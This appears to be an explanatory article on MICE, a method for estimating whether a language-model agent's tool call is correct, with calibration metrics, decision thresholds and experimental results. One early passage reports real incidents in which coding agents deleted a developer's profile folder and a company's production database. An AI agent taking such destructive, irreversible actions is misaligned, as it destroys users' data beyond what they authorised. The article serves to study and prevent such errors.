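# Model-internal confidence estimation for tool-using agents (MICE), by Nishant Subramani and colleagues

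## Why a tool-using agent needs a probability that its call is correct

Model-internal confidence estimation (MICE) estimates how likely it is that a language model has called a software tool correctly. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference; "CATs" stands for "calibrating agents with tools". The method decodes text from the model's intermediate layers, compares it with the finished output, and feeds the comparisons to a small classifier, which returns a probability. A program can use that probability to decide whether to carry out the call.

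### Tool calls and the cost of a wrong one

A tool call is a function name with arguments that a language model writes and a program can execute. A language model that acts through such calls is a tool-using agent. Aalto University's course page *Function Calling and Tool Schemas* describes the usual arrangement. The application sends the model the conversation and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its parameters. The model may answer with a call instead of ordinary text. The application then validates the call, runs the function and sends the result back. Because the model never runs anything itself, a program can always refuse a call before executing it.

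Whether an agent should refuse to run a call it may have gotten wrong depends on what the call does. In one example from Subramani and colleagues, a user asks how many grand slams Serena Williams has won, and the model writes `tennis_reference_count_grand_slams(name="venus williams")`, so the user gets her sister's total. In another, a user asks the agent to remove a file named slash.txt, and the model writes `cli(args="rm -rf /")`, a command to delete everything on the filesystem. An accuracy score counts each as one error, even though the second does far more harm.

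The second example is no longer far-fetched. In August 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that an agent had made a backup in the wrong place and, while trying to remove it, had run `rm -rf` on the developer's whole profile folder (Tom's Hardware, *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*). In April the founder of PocketOS, a small software company, had said that a coding agent deleted the company's production database and backups with a single call to a cloud provider (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). The company has since recovered the data (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Both accounts come from the people affected, and neither shows whether a probability check would have stopped the call. In the backup case the model had misread a file path, and it may well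 have written the command with high confidence.

A plain yes or no from a checker is not enough, because the same probability of being correct should lead to different decisions for different calls. An 80% chance of being right is good enough for the tennis query, but for the deletion it leaves a one-in-five chance of losing the disk. Subramani and colleagues derive an exact threshold for each case from the payoffs.

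### Raw confidence

A confidence estimator is a procedure that gives the probability that another model's output is correct. The cheapest one needs no extra machinery. A language model writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and it assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. Multiply those probabilities and the result is the raw confidence. If a call consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, its raw confidence is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684. In symbols it is

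$$\prod_{i \in S} p(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

where $S$ is the set of tokens that count. Subramani and colleagues left out the fixed labels that appear in every call ("action:" and "action input:") and anything the model wrote after the arguments, because including them made the estimates worse. They also tried taking the lowest token probability instead of the product, which would give 0.8 here, and found little effective difference.

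The probability a model assigns to a call is the probability of that exact string, not the probability that the call is correct. It can be too low for a correct call, since ten tokens at 0.95 each give a product of about 0.60, even if every one of them was obvious. Two equally good ways of writing an argument also split the probability between them, so some researchers add up the probabilities of all outputs with the same meaning. Overconfidence is more dangerous for an agent. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to MICE, found that models have improved a great deal but remain poorly calibrated and often overconfident.

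### Calibration and how to measure it

An estimator is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. When weather forecasts are well calibrated, it rains on exactly 10% of the days with a forecast 10% chance of rain (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024, *Smooth ECE*). Similarly, about 25% of the tool calls given a 25% probability of being correct should be correct.

An agent needs calibrated probabilities because its confidence threshold depends on what is at stake. If it must be 90% sure before it deletes anything, but only 60% of the calls rated 0.9 are correct, the rule does not give the intended protection. DidYouMean, an earlier system by Elias Stengel-Eskin and Benjamin Van Durme (the latter also a MICE co-author), asks the user for confirmation when the model is unsure. It gets around the calibration problem by tuning a cut-off on whatever scores are available, but a cut-off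 tuned for one balance of safety and usefulness does not carry over to another. With calibrated probabilities, a program can compute a new threshold whenever the stakes change.

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the outputs into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between the mean confidence and the share of correct outputs, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the outputs:

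$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \bar{p}_b \rvert$$

For example, suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls. Sixty fall in a bin with mean confidence 0.9, and 45 of those are correct, so the accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. The other 40 have mean confidence 0.3, and 10 are correct, so the accuracy is 0.25 and the gap is 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by each bin's share of the calls, which is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

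Expected calibration error (ECE) can depend heavily on where the bin edges fall. Suppose a model gets half its calls right, and an estimator gives 0.51 to every correct call and 0.49 to every wrong one. If both values fall in the same bin, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so the ECE is 0. If a bin edge at 0.5 separates the two groups, each group's confidence is 0.49 away from its accuracy, so the ECE is 0.49 even though the estimator hasn't changed. Błasiok and Nakkiran list this sensitivity among the known flaws of binned ECE. Removing the bins is not enough by itself, because the unbinned ECE can change drastically when the predictions change by an infinitesimal amount.

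Their replacement is smooth ECE, or smECE. It starts from each example's residual, the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) minus the stated confidence $f$. At every confidence level $t$ it averages the residuals with weights from a bell curve $K_\sigma$ centred on $t$, so that nearby examples count for more, and then it adds up the absolute values over the whole range:

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \bigl\lvert\, \mathbb{E}\,[K_\sigma(t,f)\,(y-f)] \,\bigr\rvert \, dt$$

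The curve reflects back at 0 and 1, which reduces bias at the edges. The user does not have to choose bin edges or the curve's width $\sigma$. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the procedure searches for the width that equals the resulting smECE, which is about 0.06 for the 0.51/0.49 estimator. A lower smECE is better, and zero is perfect.

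### Why a perfect score can be worthless

An estimator that gives 0.51 to every correct call and 0.49 to every wrong one separates them perfectly, but its smECE is still above zero. If half the calls are correct, an estimator that gives 0.5 to every call has an smECE of exactly 0, even though it can't tell correct calls from wrong ones.

Subramani and colleagues consider a model that is right 70% of the time. An estimator that returns 0.7 for every call is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, because 70% of the calls it rates at 0.7 are correct. It is also, in their words, "mostly useless", because it gives an agent no way to tell the 700 correct calls in a thousand from the 300 wrong ones. The agent executes all thousand if its threshold is 0.5 and none if its threshold is 0.9. An oracle that returned 1 for every correct call and 0 for every wrong one would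 have the same ECE as this estimator.

ECE can even rank estimators in the wrong order. In the ACUTE paper, Subramani and colleagues consider a model with 50% accuracy and an estimator that gives 0.75 to correct calls and 0.25 to incorrect ones. Any threshold from 0.25 up to just under 0.75 separates the two perfectly. Yet the estimator's ECE is 0.25, which is worse than the base-rate estimator's 0 and worse than that of an estimator that draws random numbers between 0.25 and 0.75. ECE also doesn't depend on the stakes. At a threshold of 0.9, the same estimator would block every call, correct or not, and its ECE would still be 0.25.

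An agent needs probabilities that match how often its calls are correct and that also differ between correct and incorrect calls. Expected calibration error (ECE) and smooth ECE (smECE) measure only the first property. To cover the second, Subramani and colleagues also scored confidence estimators by the value of the decisions an agent makes with them, a metric they named expected tool-calling utility.

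### The standard remedy: recalibration

A well-established way to correct poor raw confidence is to use labelled examples, which are past outputs already marked right or wrong. Histogram regression (HRE) divides the range of raw confidence into bins and replaces each new value with the share of training examples in its bin that were correct. The MICE experiment used 25 bins, each 0.04 wide. If a call had a raw confidence of 0.93, and 58% of the training calls between 0.92 and 0.96 were correct, HRE would return 0.58.

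Nadaraya–Watson kernel regression (NWKR) replaces the bins with a weighted average of the training outcomes, giving the most weight to examples with similar raw confidence. Subramani and colleagues followed the smECE procedure exactly for this baseline and built HRE with the same kind of histogram as ECE, so both methods should do well on calibration scores. Platt scaling maps the raw score to a probability with an S-shaped logistic curve, learning only its slope and offset.

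All of these methods take in one number per call, so they assign the same probability to two calls with a raw confidence of 0.93 even if one is right and the other wrong. When raw confidence is only weakly related to correctness, the best such a method can do is return a probability close to the base rate. Subramani (2026), in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, reports that HRE and NWKR tended to do this, and that their estimates had low calibration error but were of little use for decisions. Better estimates need more evidence about the call, which MICE takes from inside the model.

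### Hidden states and the logit lens

The models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The two larger Llama models in the MICE experiment have 32 layers and the smaller one has 28. For each token, the model computes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and every layer adds to it. The vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix to get one score (a logit) for every entry in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

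The logit lens, an interpretability technique from 2020, applies the output matrix early. It takes the hidden state from an intermediate layer and multiplies it by the same matrix, as if the remaining layers did not exist. For layer $i$ and position $t$ in the output, the top-scoring token is

$$y_t^{(i)} = \operatorname{argmax}\; h_{t-1}^{(i)}\, W_{\text{out}}$$

where $h_{t-1}^{(i)}$ is the hidden state at the previous position and $W_{\text{out}}$ is the output matrix. The multiplication is possible because each layer adds to the vector without changing its length. Doing this at every position gives a draft of the whole output as of layer $i$.

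Subramani and colleagues show such drafts from several layers of Llama3-8B-Instruct for a query about the chance of rain in Sydney over the next five days. At layers 5 and 15, the draft is a jumble of code and fragments from several scripts. By layer 25, it contains pieces of the question and the words "weather", "Sydney" and "Australia". At layer 31, it is close to a call, with a location and a number of days, but the function name is still `weather`. Only the final layer produces `forecast_weather`, with Sydney and 5 as its arguments.

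Nora Belrose and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), found that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT Neo. Even where it seems to work, layers may represent the same feature differently, which makes the intermediate predictions hard to interpret. Nonsense output at layer 5 may therefore mean only that the final matrix is unsuitable for decoding that layer, and the hidden state may still hold plenty of information. The lens also requires access to hidden states, so only the developers of a closed model can use it on that model.

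### Where the idea came from

Subramani, of Carnegie Mellon University, did the MICE work during an internship at Microsoft. His earlier research was about controlling models. In 2019, he, Samuel Bowman and Kyunghyun Cho showed that adding a chosen vector to the hidden states of an LSTM, an older kind of language model, could make it reproduce a given sentence almost exactly without changing the model's parameters. In 2022, he, Nivedita Suresh and Matthew Peters extended this to the transformer GPT-2 and coined the term "steering vector". They used the difference between the average vectors for positive and negative reviews to flip a sentence's sentiment, for example changing "very bland" desserts to "very tasty" ones.

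In his July 2026 overview of this work, Subramani complains that researchers increasingly treat language models as black boxes and rely mostly on observing their behavior. He wants researchers to use the models' internals both to control them and to know when to rely on their outputs. The steering results support using internals for control much more directly. They show that a vector can change what a model writes, but this doesn't imply that the model's vectors reveal whether the writing is correct.

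Subramani and colleagues hypothesized that a call deserves more trust if it takes shape gradually over the last half of the model's layers than if it changes drastically in the last few, even when the final probabilities are identical. A late jump could mean that the model had not converged on a call. But it could also mean that the last layers had corrected an early mistake, so the hypothesis needed testing.

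## How MICE computes a confidence and turns it into a decision

MICE's classifier learns from past calls which patterns go with correct calls, rather than assuming that a late jump is a bad sign. A separate rule then compares the classifier's probability that a new call is correct with the stakes.

### From a query to 32 numbers

The language model first generates its tool call $y$ with greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every position and is standard for this kind of task. The logit lens then decodes the hidden states from each earlier layer into a draft of the same length. These hidden states come from the model's run over the finished call, so each draft token is the layer's prediction of the next token given the real call up to that point, and a wrong prediction does not affect later ones.

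Subramani and colleagues asked Llama3-8B-Instruct for the date one year after October 15, 2022. The drafts developed much as they did for the Sydney forecast. They had random-looking tokens at layer 5 and relevant ones at layers 25 and 31, and became the actual call at layer 32.

MICE scores each draft against the finished call with BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are. A second language model, DeBERTa-xlarge-mnli, computes a vector for every token in both texts. BERTScore matches each token to the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities, so a draft with the right arguments but the wrong function name still gets partial credit. Subramani and colleagues first tried comparing the layers' probability distributions directly, but BERTScore worked significantly better. It also takes a lot of compute, since the second model must process a draft from every layer.

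A 32-layer model yields 31 similarities, one for each layer except the last, which MICE leaves out because it would only reproduce the call itself. The other input is the raw confidence, computed without the formatting tokens, which brings the total to 32 numbers per call. The 28-layer model has 28 numbers per call.

### The classifier

The classifier learns from calls labelled correct or incorrect, and each language model gets its own. MICE LR uses logistic regression, which multiplies every input by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

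$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b \,+\, w_0 c \,+\, \sum_{i=1}^{31} w_i s_i)}}$$

where $c$ is the raw confidence, $s_i$ is the similarity at layer $i$, and $b$ and the $w$'s are the learned numbers.

MICE RF uses a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs, such as whether the similarity at layer 28 is above 0.8, and the forest averages the trees' outputs. A forest can learn that a late jump matters only when raw confidence is low, which logistic regression can't do because raising a given input always moves its estimate in the same direction. Decision trees tend towards extreme probabilities, so people traditionally recalibrated random forests before using them as confidence estimators. In the ACUTE paper, Subramani and colleagues cite newer work showing that well-trained forests don't need recalibration.

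### The gradual-refinement hypothesis

Suppose two calls both have a raw confidence of 0.7. For the first, the similarity to the final call is 0.4 at layer 16, 0.6 at layer 24, 0.8 at layer 28 and 0.95 at layer 31. For the second, it stays around 0.4 until layer 31, and then the last layer abruptly produces the call. According to the hypothesis behind MICE, the first call deserves more trust. The idea draws on earlier work on question answering, where drafts from roughly the first half of the layers were unintelligible and later ones gradually became a plausible answer.

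The classifier does not enforce this. If late jumps went with correct calls, the learned weights would reflect that, so MICE could work well even if the hypothesis were wrong.

The similarities are poorly suited to catching a wrong call that the model settles on early and keeps. If the model has already written "venus williams" by layer 20 in answer to a question about Serena, the drafts will look much like those of a correct call. The inputs describe how the model arrived at its call, and none of them measures whether the call matches the user's request.

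### Deriving the threshold

To act on a probability, an agent also has to know what each outcome is worth. Subramani and colleagues use four payoffs:

| | Agent executes the call | Agent does not execute it |
|---|---|---|
| Call is correct | $tp$, positive | $fn$, about 0 |
| Call is incorrect | $fp$, negative | $tn$, about 0 |

The two payoffs for not executing a call may be slightly negative, because the agent has wasted time on it. The payoff for executing a wrong call can be very negative, for instance if the agent deletes all of a user's documents or makes a large purchase by mistake.

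Let $\hat{p}$ be the estimated probability that the call is correct. Executing it has an expected payoff of $\hat{p}\,tp + (1-\hat{p})\,fp$. Holding back has an expected payoff of $\hat{p}\,fn + (1-\hat{p})\,tn$. Executing is better when

$$\hat{p}\,(tp - fn) > (1-\hat{p})\,(tn - fp)$$

The bracket on the left is the benefit of running a correct call instead of blocking it. The bracket on the right is the benefit of blocking an incorrect call instead of running it. Solving for $\hat{p}$ gives the threshold:

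$$\hat{p} > \tau = \frac{tn - fp}{(tp - fn) + (tn - fp)}$$

It is above 0.5 whenever blocking a bad call is worth more than running a good one.

Doubling all four payoffs, or adding 5 to each, leaves the threshold where it was. That makes it possible to set $tp = 1$ and $fn = 0$ without losing anything. Subramani and colleagues then also set $tn = 0$, which does lose something. The agent now gets 1 credit for a correct call, nothing for holding back, and a loss of $k = -fp$ credits for a wrong call, and the threshold becomes

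$$\tau = \frac{k}{1 + k}$$

They tested three levels of risk:

| Risk | Cost of a wrong call | Threshold | Expected payoff of executing at 0.95 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/9 | 0.1 | +0.94 | +0.78 |
| Medium | 1 | 0.5 | +0.90 | +0.60 |
| High | 9 | 0.9 | +0.50 | −1.00 |

Suppose a correct call earns 1 credit and a wrong one loses 9. A call with confidence 0.95 then has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = +0.5 credits, so the agent should run it. At confidence 0.8, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 credits, so the agent should not run it.

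In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could apply this rule themselves, using the same payoffs and threshold but exam questions instead of tool calls. They told models that a wrong answer would lose between 0.1 and 100 points and that abstaining would lose none. The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty made it the obvious choice. The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On HLE, a very hard set of questions, this raised the scores of all ten models at high penalties. GPT-5-nano's score, for example, rose from −0.688 to −0.004.

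That supports leaving the decision to a program, as MICE does. But all ten models still scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. Their stated confidence was far too high, and the rule needs accurate probabilities to make good decisions.

### Expected tool-calling utility

Expected tool-calling utility (ETCU) is the average payoff per call for an agent that follows the rule. Out of $n$ calls, let $N_{tp}$ be the number of correct calls it executes and $N_{fp}$ the number of incorrect ones. Since a threshold of $\tau$ corresponds to a cost of $\tau/(1-\tau)$,

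$$\text{ETCU}(\tau) = \frac{N_{tp}}{n} - \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\cdot\frac{N_{fp}}{n}$$

Take again the model that gets 700 of 1,000 calls right, and the base-rate estimator that gives every call 0.7. Another estimator gives 0.95 to 500 calls, of which 475 are correct, and 0.45 to the other 500, of which 225 are correct. Both are perfectly calibrated, and ECE is 0 for both. ETCU tells them apart as soon as the stakes rise:

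| Risk | Base-rate estimator | Two-level estimator | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| High | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

At low risk, both agents execute every call. At high risk, the agent with the base-rate estimator executes none and scores 0, while the agent with the two-level estimator executes half and scores 0.475 − 9 × 0.025 = 0.25.

Medical statisticians have used the same formula since 2006 under the name "net benefit". They count patients instead of tool calls, and the threshold $P_t$ is the probability of disease at which a doctor would act. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* gives net benefit as the share of patients who are true positives minus the share who are false positives times $P_t/(1-P_t)$. People have long debated this measure, and some of their arguments also apply to tool calls.

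To compare estimators with a single number, Subramani and colleagues compute ETCU at 999 thresholds, from 0.001 to 0.999, and take the mean, which they call AUC-ETCU (for "area under the curve"). An agent that never executes anything scores 0, and an overconfident estimator can score below 0. According to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025), medical researchers don't usually average net benefit like this, partly because the result "lacks a clear interpretation".

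The average also depends heavily on the highest-stakes thresholds. At a threshold of 0.999, a wrong call loses 999 credits. If an estimator assigns a confidence of 1.0 to a wrong call, the agent runs it at every threshold and loses about 6.5 credits on average. About 45% of that loss comes from the ten thresholds from 0.990 upwards, which may be irrelevant to a given agent.

The range of thresholds can change which estimator scores best. Flores and colleagues compared models that predict breast cancer risk. Guidelines recommend preventive treatment above a risk threshold between 1.66% and 3%, and the model that did worst over all thresholds did best within that range. Someone who knows how harmful a wrong tool call would be should look at ETCU at the matching threshold and mostly ignore the area under the curve.

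### Where the payoffs are too simple

ETCU gives the same payoff for holding back whether the call was right or wrong. Subramani later called this its "one strong simplifying assumption". It is reasonable if the agent just stops, but less so if the agent does something useful instead, such as asking the user. Suppose asking earns 0.5 when the call was correct, because the user only has to click "yes", and 0 when it was wrong. At medium risk, the threshold then rises from 0.5 to 1/(0.5 + 1), or about 0.67. The agent should be surer before it acts on its own because asking is a better alternative than stopping.

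Not acting is also the right result on some tasks, and arguably deserves credit. *AgentAbstain* (2026) is a benchmark of 263 paired tasks that scores agents on both acting and abstaining when they should. In 97 of the pairs, the reason to stop appears only after the agent has started using tools, for example when a tool fails or two pieces of evidence conflict. An estimator that scores a call before it runs can't detect a problem that only the result would reveal.

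The other assumption is that a wrong call carries the same penalty whichever tool it uses. Suppose half of an agent's calls are lookups, where a mistake has a penalty of 1/9, and half are deletions, where the penalty is 9. The average penalty is about 4.6, which gives a threshold of 0.82. The agent then wrongly blocks a lookup at 0.5 confidence, although running it has an expected payoff of +0.44, and wrongly runs a deletion at 0.85 confidence, which has an expected payoff of −0.5. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that a single set of payoffs leads to "cruder decisions" and that a more careful designer would take the tool and its arguments into account.

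A designer can fix this with a separate threshold for each tool. The probabilities then have to be calibrated for each tool too, and an estimator that is calibrated over all calls can still be overconfident about deletions.

Calls also depend on one another. Subramani and colleagues point out that each payoff would ideally include everything the agent does afterwards, which is hard to estimate. Calibrated probabilities for single calls also don't combine into a calibrated probability for the whole job, because errors at different steps are correlated, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. If a job takes five calls and each has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all five are correct could range from 50%, if the errors never coincide, to 90%, if they always do. It would be 59% if the errors were independent.

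Subramani and colleagues suggest that a domain expert could set the payoffs for right and wrong actions, or that developers could learn them from data such as human preferences. These values can change whether an action is worth taking. If a correct deletion scores +1 and a wrong one scores −9, deleting at a confidence of 0.95 has an expected payoff of +0.5, but if a wrong one scores −99, the expected payoff is −4. The MICE paper warns against treating decision theory as a substitute for careful design, and in the ACUTE paper Subramani and colleagues repeat that their framework is "not a replacement for careful data analysis and system design". For example, developers can block an agent from deleting the root directory instead of choosing a confidence threshold for it.

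### EURO

The ACUTE paper replaces ETCU with expected utility renormalized by the oracle (EURO), which drops the assumption that holding back always earns 0. It starts from the two benefits in the threshold derivation, $tp - fn$ for running a correct call and $tn - fp$ for blocking an incorrect one, and scales them so that they add up to 1. The second, written $u_{ca}$, is then equal to the threshold $\tau$, and the first is $1 - u_{ca}$. With $N_{tn}$ for the number of incorrect calls that the agent blocks,

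$$\text{EURO}(u_{ca}) = \frac{(1-u_{ca})\,N_{tp} + u_{ca}\,N_{tn}}{(1-u_{ca})\,N_{\text{correct}} + u_{ca}\,N_{\text{incorrect}}}$$

The denominator is what an oracle would score by running every correct call and blocking every incorrect one. EURO is therefore 1 for the oracle and 0 for an agent that gets every decision wrong. AUC-EURO is the average EURO over all values of $u_{ca}$ from 0 to 1.

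A base-rate estimator does surprisingly well on this scale. Suppose a model is right half the time and the estimator gives 0.5 to every call. Below a threshold of 0.5 the agent runs everything, so it gets all the correct calls right and none of the incorrect ones, and EURO is $1 - u_{ca}$. From 0.5 upwards it blocks everything, and EURO is $u_{ca}$. The area is

$$\int_0^{0.5}(1-u)\,du + \int_{0.5}^{1}u\,du = 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75$$

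An estimator that can't tell a correct call from an incorrect one gets 0.75 out of 1. On the older metric it gets about 0.15, so it makes no sense to compare a EURO score with an ETCU score. For a model with 50% accuracy, the two scales look like this:

| Policy | AUC-ETCU | AUC-EURO |
|---|---|---|
| Always execute | −2.75 | 0.50 |
| Never execute | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Base-rate estimator | 0.15 | 0.75 |
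| Oracle | 0.50 | 1.00 |

EURO changes only the scale of the metric and how much each threshold counts in the average. At any single threshold, it ranks estimators of the same calls in the same order as the original metric, because the numbers of correct and incorrect calls are fixed and blocking one more incorrect call means running one fewer. EURO is an improvement because a few extreme thresholds no longer dominate the average.

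A high EURO can be misleading, though. If a model is right only 20% of the time, an agent that blocks every call gets a EURO of 0.97 at a threshold of 0.9, because most of the calls it blocks are wrong.

The area under the EURO curve is closely related to the Brier score, a much older measure defined as the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). For a model with 50% accuracy, AUC-EURO is exactly 1 minus the Brier score. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) shows how the score can mislead, using the example of a disease that 20% of patients have and that is far worse to miss than to treat unnecessarily. A test that misses half the cases has a better Brier score than one that misses 5%, because the second test raises many more false alarms. But at a threshold of 5%, the second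 test has the higher net benefit, 0.169 to 0.098. AUC-EURO can mislead in the same way for a tool-using agent because it averages over all levels of risk. Subramani and colleagues partly address this by also reporting AUC-EURO separately for the low, middle and high thirds of the risk range.

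## What the experiment on 50 APIs found

Subramani and colleagues introduced MICE in an experiment on a single dataset with three small models from Meta: Llama3-8B-Instruct, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. MICE's probabilities were about as well calibrated as those from standard recalibration, and an agent acting on them scored somewhat higher than one acting on the recalibrated probabilities. This advantage disappeared when the classifier judged calls to a tool missing from its training data.

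### Where the queries and reference calls came from

The STE dataset is named after "simulated trial and error", the procedure that produced it. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024), three of whom later worked on MICE, developed this procedure in *LLMs in the Imaginarium* to teach language models to use tools. They chose 50 APIs (interfaces through which a program can use an online service), including weather forecasts, sports statistics, Wikipedia and Google search. For each API, GPT-3.5-turbo invented a query that a user might ask, called the API, looked at the result and tried again if necessary. It did this 60 times, with a list of its earlier queries to help it avoid repeats. GPT-4 then removed the examples it judged invalid. In each remaining example, GPT-3.5-turbo's last call became the reference call.

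Subramani and colleagues put 15 examples per API, 750 in all, into the test set, and checked and corrected them by hand. They used GPT-3.5-turbo to paraphrase the remaining examples until there were about 140 per API. They used 1,500 of these to train the classifier, 750 to choose its settings, and the other 4,520 as demonstrations. Before the language model wrote each call, they gave it the eight demonstrations most similar to the query.

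Because of the paraphrasing, the 1,500 training examples cover fewer than 1,500 different situations. At most 45 original queries per API were left after the test set was filled, so each one appears about three times or more in the training pool. A training query could easily have a near-copy among the demonstrations, along with the reference call, but this was much less likely for a test query. That would make the language model more accurate on training queries than on test queries. This probably did little harm, though, because the calibration errors on the test set are low.

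### What exact matching gets wrong

Subramani and colleagues counted a call as correct only if it exactly matched the reference. This check is easy to run and repeatable, but it rejects some good calls. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) gives the example of a restaurant search with the location "NYC" where the reference has "New York". Exact matching marks the "NYC" call wrong even though both calls return the same restaurants.

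Wang and colleagues had graded more leniently on the same data. They used string matching only for arguments with a strict range of values and had ChatGPT judge the free-text ones. Even so, they found about a third of the 30 GPT-4 errors they examined hard to judge, either because two tools could do the same job or because the right answer changed from day to day. For one query, about the main causes of climate change, the reference call was a Wikipedia lookup, but GPT-4 searched Google.

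More recent benchmarks have moved away from exact matching. *PluginEval* (2026) calls it inadequate for arguments and has a language model compare their meaning with a human-verified call. Other scoring methods also produce errors. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 tasks from four tool-calling benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks (18.5%), including both successful agents marked as failing and unsuccessful ones marked as passing. STE was not one of the four, and its single calls are simpler than many of those tasks, so its error rate could be quite different.

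Wrong labels in the dataset distort scores most in the high-risk setting, where an agent that runs a correct call marked as wrong loses 9 credits instead of gaining 1.

Label errors can also favor one estimator over another. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved this for AUROC, the probability that a correct output gets a better score than an incorrect one. Errors that correlate with an estimator's scores bias the comparison, while random errors only make it noisier. In their question-answering experiments, answer length was a competitive measure of uncertainty when correctness was judged by word overlap, but it came last when a language model was the judge.

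Something similar could happen with tool calls. A long free-text argument is hard to match word for word, and its length also tends to lower its raw confidence, so raw confidence would score better by predicting mismatches in wording. MICE could benefit too, because its classifier trains on the same labels and can learn which kinds of call rarely match exactly.

### Calibration: a tie with the baselines

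These are the smooth calibration errors (smECE) on the test set, where lower is better:

| Estimator | Llama3-8B | Llama3.1-8B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.184 | 0.229 | 0.312 |
| HRE | 0.041 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| NWKR | 0.039 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| MICE LR | 0.037 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| MICE RF | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.041 |

Raw confidence has more than four times the calibration error of any other estimator in the table. The other four do not differ significantly. Anyone who only wants calibrated probabilities can therefore use HRE or NWKR, which need no hidden states or second language model. Any reason to prefer MICE over these two has to come from its usefulness, not its calibration.

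### Utility: a lead at medium and high risk

The expected tool-calling utility (ETCU) scores do separate the estimators. In this table 0 is the score for never acting:

| Model | Estimator | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk | AUC-ETCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | NWKR | 0.356 | 0.027 | 0.000 | 0.118 |
| | MICE LR | 0.356 | 0.055 | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| | MICE RF | 0.356 | 0.100 | 0.024 | 0.144 |
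| Llama3.1-8B | NWKR | 0.239 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.063 |
| | MICE LR | 0.239 | 0.051 | 0.000 | 0.071 |
| | MICE RF | 0.248 | 0.072 | 0.023 | 0.104 |
| Llama3.2-3B | NWKR | 0.233 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.057 |
| | MICE LR | 0.232 | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.073 |
| | MICE RF | 0.237 | 0.071 | 0.013 | 0.095 |

HRE's AUC-ETCU was 0.110, 0.060 and 0.057, so it did no better than NWKR on any of the three models.

At low risk, the best policy is to execute nearly everything, so a good estimator helps little. At medium risk, MICE RF significantly beat both HRE and NWKR on all three models. At high risk, its lead was significant for the two 8B models but not for Llama3.2-3B. MICE LR had a significant lead only at medium risk, and only for Llama3.1-8B. On AUC-ETCU, both versions of MICE were nearly always significantly better than the baselines.

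Subramani and colleagues used permutation tests with a significance cut-off of 0.05. They tested each version of MICE 30 times (five scores, two baselines, three models), so one or two results could have been significant by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the medium-risk result, which held in all six comparisons.

Raw confidence was dangerous at high risk, where it scored −0.323, −0.579 and −1.528. An agent has to execute at least 128 wrong calls out of 750 to score as low as −1.528, and Llama3.2-3B had given every one of those calls a probability above 0.9. Recalibration removes this danger, but mostly by making the agent stop acting. Subramani's 2026 overview describes HRE and NWKR as abstaining on every input at medium and high risk, which fits most of their scores. MICE RF was the only estimator that identified calls worth running at high risk.

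### How large the gain is

The estimates that follow are arithmetic on the published scores, and the MICE paper does not give them.

First, the models were wrong more often than right. An agent that executes everything at low risk scores $a - (1-a)/9$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy. For Llama3-8B, that score was 0.356, which implies an accuracy of about 42%. The same calculation gives about 31% for each of the other two models. Scoring by exact match probably explains part of the low accuracy. Wang and colleagues had measured 62.9% for the older Llama-2-13B using more lenient scoring and eight examples in the prompt, though they had also narrowed its choice to 15 tools.

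For a base-rate estimator, the area under the curve is

$$a + (1-a)\ln(1-a)$$

or 0.104 for Llama3-8B. A perfect policy would get 0.42. MICE RF's 0.144 therefore covers 0.040 of a possible 0.316, which is 13% of the distance. For Llama3.1-8B it covers about 19%, and for Llama3.2-3B about 16%. NWKR covers roughly 4%, 3% and 1%. MICE RF got several times further than NWKR and still left more than four-fifths of the possible improvement on the table.

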